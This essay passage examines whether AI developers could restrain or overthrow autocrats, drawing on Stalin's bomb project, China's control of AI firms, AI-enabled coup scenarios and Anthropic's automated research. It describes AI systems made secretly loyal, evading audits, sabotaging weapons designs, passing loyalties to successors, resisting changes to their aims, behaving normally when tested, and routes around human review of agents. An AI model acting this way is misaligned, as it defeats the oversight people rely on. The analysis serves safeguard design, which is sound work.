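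Beria found a better check for the bomb itself. A Soviet physicist, Mikhail Meshcheryakov, had watched an American nuclear test in 1946 as an invited observer. For the first Soviet test, in August 1949, the organisers placed him some kilometres from the explosion. Beria drove up to him soon afterwards and asked whether it had looked like the American one. The first Soviet bomb also followed the American plutonium design, which the spy Klaus Fuchs had described, so Beria was checking the physicists' work against a design that had already worked.

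A ruler who buys AI agents could copy part of this by comparing his builders' model with a foreign one or hiring someone who had worked on a better system. But an agent's good performance doesn't prove that it is loyal, whereas a nuclear explosion proves that the bomb's builders did what the ruler asked. An agent could also change sides after passing its tests, which a bomb can't do.

The physicists' usefulness protected them and sometimes people near them. The Independent's *Obituary* of Khariton reports that he was one of the few people who could telephone Beria and tell him not to exile someone because he needed that person. Holloway thinks Beria shielded the Jewish scientists because they were useful, and would have stopped if they had proved useless. According to a well-known story, Beria prepared a list of punishments in case the first test failed, and reused it for medals when the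 test succeeded, so that those marked for execution became Heroes of Socialist Labour. Nobody has found such a list, and Holloway doesn't believe the story, though he thinks it shows how the scientists understood their position.

Some Soviet scientists could also stay out of nuclear weapons work. Andrei Sakharov, a young theoretical physicist, turned down the atomic bomb project more than once before he was drawn into hydrogen bomb research. Scientists could decline privately, but saying publicly that the bomb was wrong would have been dangerous. Peter Kapitsa, a member of the project's special committee, complained to Stalin in late 1945 that Beria was like a conductor who could wave the baton but couldn't read the score. Kapitsa left the committee and lost his institute the following year, but he survived, and Beria stayed in charge of the project.

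### The conference that never met

In 1949 the physicists' usefulness may have protected physics as a whole. In August 1948 a meeting of the agricultural academy had condemned genetics, and Trofim Lysenko, whose rival theories suited Soviet ideology, had taken control of biology. Some physicists and philosophers wanted a similar victory over relativity and quantum mechanics, which they considered incompatible with Soviet materialism. The authorities approved a national conference for 21 to 26 March 1949.

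According to Osservatorio Balcani e Caucaso's *Stalin, the big bang and quantum physics*, the organisers invited 600 physicists to a conference that was supposed to reject both theories. Officially, it was about the state of physics and how to teach it. The attack developed over three months of planning sessions, in which physicists from Moscow University were especially active. They had long resented the Academy of Sciences, whose members controlled the journals and much of the money, and political accusations gave them a way to fight back. A ruler who lets rival experts inspect one another can expect similar attacks. The rivals understand the work, but they may also invent faults in it.

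The conference never took place. According to the usual story, Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, told Beria that the bomb's design depended on both theories, and Beria took this to Stalin. In another version, Kurchatov warned Stalin himself. The best-known detail, which is best treated as an anecdote, is Stalin's supposed reply that Beria should leave the physicists alone because "we can always shoot them later". *Stalin and the Bomb*, a review of Holloway's book, links this remark to the cancelled conference, while TheArticle's *Stalin's bomb* links it to Beria's requests to arrest scientists.

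The physicist Lev Landau joked that the survival of Soviet physics was the first successful case of nuclear deterrence. It is plausible that the bomb protected physics, since Stalin cancelled the conference only months before the first Soviet atomic test, but he may have had other reasons. The suppression of genetics is an imperfect comparison, because Lysenko had won Stalin's personal support and the critics of modern physics had not.

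The bomb may have saved physics, but it didn't protect scientists in other fields. Sergei Vavilov, the physicist who headed the Academy of Sciences, had to praise Lysenko's biology in public, although his brother Nikolai, a famous geneticist, had died in prison in 1943. The physicists had no influence over Stalin's police, his succession, or whether he would use the bomb.

### Sakharov after the hydrogen bomb

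Sakharov was an indispensable scientist, but he had little influence over how his weapons were used. In 1955, at a banquet after a successful hydrogen bomb test, he toasted the hope that such bombs would explode only over test sites and never over cities. He later recalled that Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the officer in charge, answered with a crude joke. Sakharov took it to mean that the scientists should make the weapons and leave their use to others. In 1961 he asked Nikita Khrushchev not to resume nuclear tests. Khrushchev rebuked him in front of his colleagues, and the tests went ahead.

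In 1968 Sakharov's essay calling for intellectual freedom and cooperation with the West appeared abroad, and the authorities barred him from secret work. By then the Soviet Union had a large arsenal and many other weapons scientists, so it could manage without him. He campaigned for political prisoners and won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1975. In January 1980, after he criticised the invasion of Afghanistan, the government exiled him without trial to Gorky, a city closed to foreigners. Mikhail Gorbachev let him return to Moscow in December 1986, and Sakharov took a seat in the new Soviet parliament in 1989.

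He therefore had the most influence on Soviet politics about twenty years after he stopped building weapons. His influence came from his fame and courage, and from a leader who had begun to tolerate opposition. His past services and international reputation may have spared him a labour camp, but he still spent nearly seven years in exile.

### How China controls its AI companies

The Chinese government combines several of the means in the table. Under the Communist Party's constitution, any company with at least three Party members must form a Party organisation, and the large technology companies have Party committees. The state can also buy a small stake with special rights in a company. In 2021 a state-backed investor took 1 percent of a Beijing subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and could appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. These arrangements let officials monitor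 a company and influence its decisions, while private managers still run it.

In 2020 and 2021 the government showed its power over those managers. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, publicly criticised China's financial regulators. Days later they halted the stock market listing of his payments company, Ant Group, which would have been the largest listing in history at the time. In April 2021 regulators fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about 2.8 billion dollars, for abusing its market position. That July they ordered app stores to remove the taxi service Didi, which had listed its shares in New York a few days earlier. Besides teaching managers to obey, the regulators had economic reasons for some of these actions, including competition and financial risk.

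Chinese technology shares lost much of their value, and investors became wary of the sector. The government later softened its tone. In February 2025 Xi Jinping met leading entrepreneurs in Beijing, including Ma and Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek. The government wanted private companies to invest and compete with American ones again, so it treated their founders more warmly, but it gave them no formal protection against another crackdown.

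China's rules for generative AI took effect in August 2023. A company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must register its algorithm and pass a security assessment. Baidu presented its chatbot, Ernie, in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only at the end of August. The checks concentrate on matters such as forbidden content and training data, so they could miss a model that has a narrow hidden loyalty but answers questions about Chinese history correctly. The rules also exempt organisations that develop or use a model without offering it to the public, so they would not cover every AI agent inside the state.

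Chinese authorities have also tried to stop skilled people from leaving. In early 2025, American news outlets reported that officials had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs not to visit the United States, and that DeepSeek was holding some employees' passports. These reports relied largely on unnamed sources, so it is hard to tell how widely such limits apply.

The clearest case is Manus, a company that makes AI agents. Its parent, Butterfly Effect, began in China and moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore after an American venture capital firm led an investment in it. In December 2025 Meta announced that it would buy Manus for about $2 billion, and the deal closed early in 2026. According to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*, several Chinese regulators began reviewing the deal in January, and in March the authorities restricted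 two co-founders from leaving the country. Thubron's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion Manus deal over national security concerns* identifies the two men reportedly affected as the chief executive, Xiao Hong, and the chief scientist, Ji Yichao.

On 27 April China's main economic planning agency ordered Meta and Manus to undo Meta's purchase of Manus, although Meta had already built Manus's technology into some of its products. CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* (2026) reports that Manus left Meta in August and went back to operating independently. *'Independent company': Manus leaves Meta after China block* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that Manus planned to delete some user data on 24 August.

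The Chinese government thus reversed the completed sale of a Singapore-based company to an American one. It could do so partly because Manus still had engineers in Beijing and Wuhan, and probably also because its founders were in China when the review began. The travel ban was easy to impose and put pressure on the people Meta had most wanted to hire.

This kind of pressure may hurt China more in the long run. Small (2026) reports in *Meta Thought It Had a $2 Billion Deal for AI Startup Manus* that the order alarmed founders who had hoped to escape interference from both governments by moving to Singapore. Other founders may now leave earlier and take all their engineers with them, or never start a company in China. Thubron also mentions reports that officials told ByteDance and two AI developers, Moonshot AI and StepFun, not to accept American investment without approval. If so, these companies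 will have less money to spend on chips and staff.

In the Manus case, Beijing objected to valuable technology passing to a rival country, and nothing in the public record suggests that the founders had defied the Party. None of this proves that Beijing fears disloyal models. The Manus case does show that a government can value builders enough to keep them in the country even if they gain no power over it.

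### When being needed becomes a check

Indispensable people can get a concession from a ruler if he would rather grant it than lose them. Stalin could cancel a conference or let Khariton keep a colleague and give up almost nothing. He would have gone without the bomb rather than share power, and the physicists did not ask him to share it. If they had, he could have imprisoned a few and frightened the rest into continuing their work, as he had done with other specialists.

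AI builders might be able to ask for more than the scientists who built Stalin's bomb. Stalin needed the bomb against foreign enemies, but his police could arrest people without it. If a ruler's police were mainly AI agents that stopped working without constant maintenance, he could lose power if he lost the builders. To keep them at work, he might accept real limits, such as a rule that the agents would not arrest judges. He would have much less reason to accept such limits if he held a copy of the model's weights that his own staff could keep running for a few years.

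The builders would also have to act together to resist the ruler. Suppose he needs at least 15 of 20 senior engineers. If one refuses an order, the ruler can imprison him and carry on with 19, but if six refuse at once, the work stops. Each engineer therefore wants to know what the others will do before he risks anything, as army officers do in a coup. The ruler can make it dangerous to ask by putting a security officer in every laboratory, even one who understands nothing about AI.

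As long as the ruler needs them, engineers who can't refuse together may still keep their homes, salaries and lives, as most of the bomb physicists did. To restrain him, they would have to be able to stop work together when he can't run the state without them, and to ask for something that protects people other than themselves. A group that could do this would look to him much like one preparing a coup, so he would have good reason to break it up before it made any demand.

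## How developers could take power themselves

Engineers who can stop a ruler's AI police agents by refusing to maintain them may also be able to tell those agents whom to arrest. If they did, they would be taking over the ruler's power rather than limiting it. No one is known to have tried this, and the argument that it could succeed rests on a few recent reports and scenarios, mostly about the United States.

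### Doing without accomplices

*AI-enabled coups*, published in April 2025 by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways in which AI could remove a coup plotter's need for human help. Without it, Davidson and his co-authors note, a plotter needs soldiers to seize buildings and staff to run the state afterwards, and any of these people can refuse or reveal the plot. The AI systems they have in mind would outperform the best human experts at designing weapons, planning, persuading and hacking. They judged such systems to be far beyond anything that existed in 2025.

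Singular loyalty is mainly useful to heads of state and military commanders, because they have the formal authority to decide whom the machines obey. If robots replace soldiers, no soldiers are left to refuse an illegal order. In one of the report's scenarios, engineers train military robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without making clear which comes first. The robots therefore obey some illegal orders, even though the engineers never meant to prepare a coup.

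A hidden loyalty in AI systems would be useful to the head of an AI company because he has no authority over an army. At present he would need skilled staff to plant one, and they would know what he was doing. If AI systems did most of the company's research, he could order them to make the next model loyal to him, and that model could pass the loyalty on to its successors. The army might eventually buy equipment that these models had designed.

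The third risk is that a few people get access to much better AI than anyone else has. Davidson and his co-authors estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company could run between a million and ten billion copies of a system that used computing power as efficiently as a human brain. The range is so wide because estimates of the brain's computing power differ by a factor of 10,000. Someone with sole control of such a workforce could use it to design weapons without human engineers who might report him, or to hack the army's existing drones. In another scenario, officers hack the AI adviser that most of the army uses and use it to tell everyone at once that the coup has broad support. The plotters Singh studied had to create that impression in person or by radio.

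A company head could combine the three. He might begin with AI staff that openly obeyed only him, use them to plant hidden loyalties in the models he sold, and keep the best model for his own planning. Davidson and his co-authors think he would probably seek more modest power at first, without intending to rule. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that companies will use their most advanced systems internally before anyone else sees them, and warn that a company could gain a great deal of power this way without outsiders noticing.

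### From an AI company to the White House

*How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, an AI Futures Project scenario by Alex Kastner, follows the head of an imaginary American company from July 2027. The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts the development of AI, took the dates from one of its earlier scenarios and thinks similar events could happen on a different timetable.

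The company head fears that the government will soon push him aside. AI systems already do most of his company's research, and he has private access to one that never refuses a request and keeps no record of what he asks. It tells him that it could make the company's models secretly loyal to him if someone switched off some of the automated monitoring. He has many of the necessary permissions. He gets the rest from a few submissive employees, who think they are helping with a confidential search for spies. The company's AI systems then train the next model to be secretly loyal to him.

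Soon afterwards the president sets up a committee to oversee the company, and the company head loses his special access. The committee comes too late, because the model it supervises is already loyal to the company head and advises the committee's members. The model makes its successor loyal to him too. Citing national security, the government then gives his project the computing power of rival companies. The rivals suspect him and demand an audit, but their weaker systems find nothing.

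The new model spreads through the economy and the government. The Pentagon is wary and asks it only to design separate, narrower systems for weapons, but the model leaves hidden flaws in them. It also improves the company head's public image and quietly damages his opponents'. In 2028 a friendly politician wins the presidency and makes the company head a special adviser. He replaces the president's other advisers one at a time until he makes the real decisions and the president only announces them, so he never needs to stage a coup.

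Whether he succeeds depends almost entirely on the short period in which he disables the monitoring, because the institutions that could stop him afterwards rely on advice or tests that his model can influence.

### What the scenario assumes, and how likely it might be

Above all, the scenario assumes that developers can reliably give AI systems the goals they intend. It also assumes that other people cannot reliably check those goals, since otherwise somebody would catch the company head. AI Futures Project admits that these assumptions are in tension, because a developer who can't tell what goals a model has will struggle to know whether he gave it the right ones. It says many people at leading AI companies seem to accept both assumptions, while safety researchers tend to doubt the first. The tension may be smaller than it looks, because the company head knows which goals he trained into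 the model and can keep his best tests to himself, while an auditor has to search for something unknown.

One company must also have a commanding lead, and its head must want power badly enough to take it when he can.

He would also have to be very confident in the AI system, because one that helps him take power looks the same from outside as one that uses him and discards him later. In the AXRP interview, the host, Daniel Filan, suggests that even a one in twenty chance of being discarded should deter an executive who already has a comfortable life. Davidson replies that the company may have accepted that risk when it decided to release the model, and that making the model loyal to the executive might not increase it much. But he concedes that a plotter would want to get his model into the army faster than he otherwise would, so someone who worried about losing control of it might hold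 back.

Members of the AI Futures Project estimate a 2 to 20 percent chance that a company head uses AI to become dictator of the world, provided that AI systems do not take over by themselves first. Their estimate would be higher if it included small groups. Someone who accepts this estimate but thinks there is a 50 percent chance of AI systems taking over first would put the overall risk at 1 to 10 percent.

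Davidson puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States, whether by a president or a company, at about 10 percent, a number he calls "very made up". He reaches it by supposing that a coup needs a couple of unlikely steps, each with a chance of perhaps 40 percent, and then wonders whether it should be higher because there are two routes. His guesses and Kastner's are not independent, since Kastner draws heavily on Davidson's report and thanks him for feedback. The guesses show that some people who have thought hard about the danger take it seriously, but a ruler can't learn from them how likely it is.

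### If the ruler has already replaced his officials

The company head in the scenario has to deal with a president, a committee, rival firms, the Pentagon and an election. In an autocracy that had replaced its officials with AI agents, a builder would face fewer people who could refuse to obey him. He would also take over a working state. The tax agents would go on collecting money and the police agents making arrests, even though the orders now came from him. Unlike Ghana's former military government, the builder would need little cooperation from other people.

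The historian Yuval Noah Harari argues in *Nexus* (2024) that an AI trying to seize power in the United States would have to manipulate the president, Congress, the Supreme Court, the state governors and the press, while in a dictatorship it might have to manipulate only one person. He imagines a security algorithm that wakes a dictator in the night, warns that the defence minister is about to kill him, and asks for permission to strike first. If the dictator always believes such warnings, the algorithm can decide who survives in his government. Harari describes an algorithm taking power for itself, but a developer who could write its warnings would have the same power over the dictator.

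One strong defence can protect less well than several weak ones. Suppose a plotter in a democracy has to overcome five institutions and has a 30 percent chance with each. If the outcomes are independent, he has about a 0.24 percent chance of overcoming all five. A plotter who had only a 5 percent chance against a well-protected autocrat would still be about twenty times more likely to succeed. These numbers are invented, and the independence is doubtful, because a frightened court may give in once a parliament has.

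On the other hand, a builder in an autocracy would find it harder to prepare. The company head in the scenario can meet whom he likes, use an unmonitored system and cultivate politicians. In an autocrat's laboratory, a security officer may sit with the builders and read their messages. Davidson thinks China and Russia are at very high risk of an executive coup, in which the leader uses AI to remove the last limits on his power, because their leaders have already removed many of the others. A leader that strong is also better placed to arrest a builder he suspects.

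A developer's best opportunity to take power might come when the ruler dies or falls seriously ill. Human guards would turn to a son, a general or a party committee for orders, but AI guards would need a verified command from whoever their instructions named, and an engineer would have to enter the new name. If the ruler had left no clear heir, or had kept his choice secret to stop the heir plotting against him, the engineer might be able to choose the name.

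### Replacing the ruler, ruling through him or sharing power

A builder who replaced the ruler openly would gain the most and run the greatest risk. Like the general in McMahon and Slantchev's model, he would inherit the ruler's enemies. He would also need any remaining human soldiers, foreign governments and the public to accept him, despite having no title, party or family claim. Some agencies might still run on another company's AI model.

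The builder could avoid much of this by keeping the ruler in office and governing through him, as Kastner's company head does with the president. Kastner compares the company head to a shogun, one of the military rulers who governed Japan while an emperor kept the throne. The ruler would still give the speeches and take the blame for failures. The ruler might not even know he had lost power, if the builder controlled the reports he read.

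This arrangement can end suddenly if the ruler finds out. Harari gives the example of the Roman emperor Tiberius, who retired to the island of Capri and let Sejanus, the commander of his guard, control the information that reached him. Sejanus effectively ruled Rome until AD 31, when Tiberius secretly appointed a new commander, Macro, and had Sejanus executed. Tiberius could do this because his human guards would obey a different officer. If one builder's model had run the whole guard, he would have had nobody to appoint in Sejanus's place. Macro was also a danger to Tiberius, and according to the historian Tacitus, he had the emperor smothered six years later.

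A builder could also bargain openly, for example by demanding a veto over who controls the agents. He might use the veto to protect other people, or only to protect his company's profits. On Svolik's account, such a deal lasts only while each side can punish the other for breaking it. The builder could stop the agents, and the ruler could arrest the builder if he had human police who did not depend on the agents. To escape the arrangement, the ruler would try to get a copy of the weights and train new engineers, while the builder would try to put his agents in charge of the last human units.

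Suppose a builder values ruling openly at 100, ruling secretly at 80, sharing power at 40, staying loyal at 20 and a failed attempt at minus 100. If his chances of success are 50 percent for open rule, 80 percent for secret rule and 95 percent for sharing power, those options are worth 0, 44 and 33 on average, so he does best to rule in secret. If better audits cut his chance of ruling undetected to below about 74 percent, he would do better to bargain for a share of power. But if audits are still poor and the ruler is likely to shoot anyone who proposes a bargain, the builder still does best to rule in secret, because his next-best option is to stay loyal, which is worth only 20.

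### Reasons to doubt that builders could do it

Armed force in every country still rests mainly with human beings, so a builder with an excellent model and no soldiers would be in a weak position if the army came for him. Small forces have sometimes been enough to take power. *AI-enabled coups* cites the 60 troops who deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and the ten soldiers who carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. But those plotters succeeded because the rest of the army stood aside, and it might not do so for an engineer. The lack of soldiers is a serious obstacle for now, but it becomes less of one as a ruler automates his guards. A ruler who worried about builders would therefore have a reason to keep some human guards, despite the dangers they bring.

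Even in an automated army, one company's general-purpose model would probably not control every weapon. Davidson expects hundreds of different systems to run hundreds of kinds of equipment, with contractors and the military reviewing their designs. He thinks it might be too hard to keep hidden control over all these systems. Hidden control would be easier if a ruler bought one system for everything to save money.

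Rival companies could also make such a takeover harder. Davidson thinks that even two independent companies would provide much of the protection, since each could audit the other's models. One company's system could run a robot while the other's had the power to shut it down. Rising costs or a government merger could reduce the number of leading companies, though Davidson and his co-authors note that more than twenty groups have trained the most expensive models since 2020, compared with four between 2000 and 2020. In the scenario, the winning company leads its American rivals by only three to six months, similar to some gaps between companies today. Such a lead would be decisive only if AI were improving much faster than it is now. An autocrat who had merged his country's AI companies would have removed the protection that rivals provide.

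A company's staff might notice a plot and report it. Davidson agrees that a company could not simply tell its employees to keep quiet about a coup. The company also could not easily hide the evidence forever, since someone might invent a better test five years later, run it on a stored copy of the model, and discover its secret loyalty. Engineers plotting to train such a model would ideally have the help of the colleagues who test it, or at least access to the tests so that they could teach the model to pass them. Plotting becomes easier if AI systems replace most of the staff. Even now, a single insider can sometimes act alone, as with the change to Grok's prompt.

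An autocrat can also arrest the head of a company the same day to stop him from taking power, while a democratic government may need years to win a case against a monopoly. This is probably the best argument that builders would have less chance in an autocracy. But it holds only if the autocrat learns of the plot in time and has someone to make the arrest. If the police are AI agents that the builder maintains, the autocrat would have to rely on the builder's own system to arrest him.

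Nobody is known to have attempted this. That is weak evidence about the future, because the AI systems it would require did not exist in 2025. A successful secret attempt might leave no public record, but the lack of a record isn't evidence that one has happened. There is some evidence that builders have considered the danger. AI Futures Project quotes an email, released in a lawsuit, in which OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever warned against a structure "where you could become a dictator if you chose to". He was writing to Elon Musk, another co-founder, during an argument over who should control the company. The email shows that he thought such a structure was possible, but not that anyone intended to use it.

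### Which safeguards an autocrat could use

Davidson and his co-authors say their proposed safeguards are specific to democracies, though many of the principles apply more widely. The table compares the main safeguards.

| Safeguard | What it depends on in a democracy | What would happen in an autocracy |
|---|---|---|
| Rules that stop AI systems from helping with a coup | Published rules, contracts and courts | The ruler could forbid plots against himself, but nobody could enforce rules that bound him |
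| Audits for hidden loyalties | Independent auditors who can see the model, its training data and the code | He would want them, but his auditors might side with the builders or a rival |
| Security that also restrains company executives | Several people who must approve sensitive changes | He could impose this, and has a strong motive to |
| Several providers for military AI | A competitive market | He could do this if he had several capable providers |
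| A limit on how many military systems one person can direct | A legislature and courts that can stop the head of state | He would probably exempt himself |
| Sharing powerful AI with people outside the government | Opposition parties, journalists and researchers | He would be arming his opponents |

An autocrat could therefore adopt most of the safeguards that restrain builders and reject those that restrain him. If the safeguards he adopted worked, they would make his position more secure. Someone who mainly feared dictatorship might not want to help him build them, although a builder who seized power could be just as bad for the autocrat's subjects.

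Some proposals would be particularly useful to an autocrat. AI Futures Project recommends tamper-proof monitoring of every AI company employee by the time AI systems can hide their goals and train their successors. It also suggests that no single person or AI system should understand all of the monitoring. This would have stopped the company head in the scenario, who relied on an AI assistant that knew where the company's defences were weak. An autocrat would be tempted to exempt himself or his security chief, and a plotter could then use that exemption.

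Stix and colleagues want companies to set rules on who may use their most advanced internal systems, create two bodies to oversee that use, and tell government agencies what the systems can do. They reviewed more than 20 passed or proposed legal texts on AI in the United States and the European Union, and found most could be read as covering systems a company uses only internally. In China, the exemption for systems not offered to the public could let a builder keep his most powerful model outside the rules. Officials could still demand to inspect it, but only if they knew it existed.

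No set of rules can cover every case, so someone has to interpret the rules in a crisis. Davidson and his co-authors consider training AI systems to follow the rulings of a committee. They warn that the committee could stage a coup if the systems deferred to it completely. Human soldiers would probably ignore a supreme court that suddenly claimed the right to govern, but AI soldiers trained to defer completely would obey a committee that made the same claim. An autocrat would presumably make himself the committee. His AI systems would then accept his interpretation of any rule, but they would also accept the interpretation of a builder who could impersonate him.

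## Whether the dependence lasts once AI builds AI

Builders can refuse or betray a ruler because few other people can do their work. But AI companies increasingly use their own models to write code, run experiments and help train newer models. Some people expect AI systems to eventually design and train their successors without human help, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. A ruler might then no longer need most of the builders he now has to trust.

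### How much of the work AI already does

Most of the published figures are Anthropic's measurements of its own work. *When AI builds itself* reports that Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic concedes that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the real gain, because it counts lines of code and not their quality.

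Builders also have to decide which problems to work on and which results to trust. In a project that Anthropic published in April, AI agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The project measured how much of the gap they could close between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. A ruler with such agents would still depend on whoever wrote the scoring rules, because the agents will pursue a high score just as hard when the rules reward the wrong thing.

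Claude's judgement also seems to be improving. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked several versions of Claude what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, compared their suggestions with what the human did. It preferred the suggestion from the best model of November 2025 51 percent of the time, and the one from the best model of April 2026 64 percent of the time. Because Anthropic picked only moments when the human chose badly, the model may still do worse than people on ordinary decisions.

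In September Anthropic introduced an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the scale, developed by the research group Epoch AI, runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. Anthropic put 26 percent of the work at this level in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, and none at AL5. It drew these figures from internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that Anthropic acknowledges two weaknesses: there is no standard method, and AI systems help judge AI's work.

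The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI claims "strong progress" towards its target of an AI researcher by March 2028. Outsiders can't yet check this target against anything.

### Whether the pace has doubled

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the threshold for dramatic acceleration in Anthropic's safety policy. The company must observe or expect a rate of model improvement twice that of the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research, and the speed-up must plausibly come from AI rather than from extra computing power or other inputs.

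In a public report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled the pace. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where it put its central estimate just below a twofold speedup and called a larger one plausible.

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, read the private version and spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026),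 benchmark scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before, but the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other methods of analysis and fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

On 10 November Anthropic announced in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that the decision rests on what it expects from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, Anthropic had judged that Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not meet the threshold, though it called this uncertain. Anthropic has therefore given up its August position without claiming to have observed the doubling in a released model.

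Whether a ruler can do without engineers depends less on how much AI speeds up AI research than on whether it can do that research unsupervised. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting them. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes METR's finding that AI cannot yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training, although researchers described signs that this might change soon.

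Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express, but the company improved its models only about twice as fast. If AI speeds up 55 percent of the work twelvefold and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job takes about half as long, and the unchanged part takes up about 91 percent of the remaining time. If people do that part, they can delay nearly all the work. But the staff may have overestimated their productivity, and much of the slow part may consist of waiting for computers, in which case whoever allocates the chips would have the influence.

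People who expect full automation soon are extrapolating from a short trend. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi writes that a naive extrapolation puts it less than a year away. METR found no clear obstacle in the next twelve months, but its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the assessment. Anthropic describes a future in which progress stalls because good research judgement can't be trained with more data and computing power, though it considers this unlikely. Outsiders can't easily judge how soon full automation will come, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, explained that publishing it could show competitors how to go faster.

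### Fewer people who can refuse

As AI does more of the work, the people still needed to produce a model will probably be executives, technical leads who approve training, and staff who oversee the AI agents. Executives may be among the last to be replaced, partly because they decide whom to replace.

Anthropic already has very few people looking at what its agents do. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were running at once on its most-used internal platform in August. Software checks every action before it happens. A second system flags roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automated review and sends about 50 of the most serious cases to people. A small team could read 50 cases a week, but an engineer who changed how the system ranks cases could keep a particular one from reaching that team.

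A smaller group could find it easier or harder to refuse a ruler, depending on whether its members can replace one another. The ruler who needed 15 of his 20 senior engineers could be stopped by six refusals. If each engineer independently has a 30 percent chance of refusing an order, the chance of at least six refusals is about 58 percent. Now suppose AI does the engineering, and the ruler needs approval from any one of three supervisors, each with the same 30 percent chance of refusing. All three would have to refuse to stop him, and the chance of that is 2.7 percent. If he needs approval from all three, a single refusal is enough, and the chance rises to about 66 percent.

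A rule that several people must approve each sensitive change protects the ruler against tampering, but it also gives each of them a veto. He would probably want to keep the rule for changes his builders propose and waive it for his own orders.

The remaining builders may understand less of what they approve. Anthropic quotes one employee who had not written any code for about five months, and another who sometimes realises, when everything breaks, that they have no idea what they have been doing. Builders could become like the emperors in Niu's account, who kept the right to decide but relied on other people's drafts. A ruler who bribed or arrested such a builder might find that the builder had little real control over the model.

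Builders won't become replaceable everywhere at the same time. According to The Indian Express, the models behind Anthropic's acceleration are internal and unreleased. A foreign ruler who can only rent or download released models would still need skilled engineers after the leading companies had stopped needing most of theirs. A ruler who controlled one of those companies could do without them much sooner.

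### Loyalties that pass from one model to the next

A model that helps build its successor may write some of the training text, score the new model's answers, edit the training code or design the tests. If the older model has a hidden loyalty, it could use any of these tasks to pass that loyalty on to the new model. The person who planted the original loyalty would not have to do anything more, and might have left the company years earlier.

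This would make dismissing a disloyal engineer, one of a ruler's usual remedies, less effective. When people build each model, the remaining engineers can train a replacement model. If a disloyal model had helped to produce every later model, they would have to return to a version from before the tampering and repeat the later work without using any of the suspect models. They would need the old data and code as well as the old weights, and a ruler who had bought only finished models would not have the data or code.

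Further training might also remove the loyalty without anyone intending it. If someone plants it nine months into a year of training, the remaining three months could weaken or erase it, unless the model has also learned to resist changes to its aims and to behave normally when it suspects a test. Training a model to do all this is harder than giving it a preference for one person. The attacker could wait until the end of training, but developers keep updating their models after release, so even a late change may have to survive more training.

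A loyalty with a 90 percent chance of passing to each new model would have about a 59 percent chance of reaching the fifth. If the chance of passing were 50 percent, the chance of reaching the fifth would be only about 3 percent. Each new model also gives the ruler another opportunity to find the loyalty. A test that detects it one time in five would have about a 67 percent chance of detecting it at least once in five generations, if the results were independent. They would not be independent if the testers repeated the same mistake each time, or if the disloyal model helped write the tests.

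Faster progress leaves less time for these tests. A three-week audit takes up about 12 percent of the time between models if they appear every six months, but half of it if they appear every six weeks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) illustrates the general problem of making the same decisions with much less time to think. In its thought experiment, the past century's technology arrives on schedule, but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. A ruler this short of time could ask an AI adviser to help him keep up, but he would then need to know whom the adviser served.

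According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay of 30 November that the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research meant to make later models more capable. He also wrote that AI can't yet build its own successor but may be able to in the near future. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company can check whether Anthropic follows the rule. The rule also exempts work on alignment, security and safety. The exemption is understandable, since better models may do this work better, but it would let a disloyal model influence the methods people use to detect disloyalty.

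### Four cases

The ruler's position also depends on whether researchers solve alignment, meaning that developers can reliably give a model the aims they choose. Even then, a buyer may be unable to check what those aims are. Kastner's scenario of a company head who takes power depends on developers having this control while buyers can't check how they used it.

| Alignment | Who develops AI | Whom the ruler depends on | Who can refuse him |
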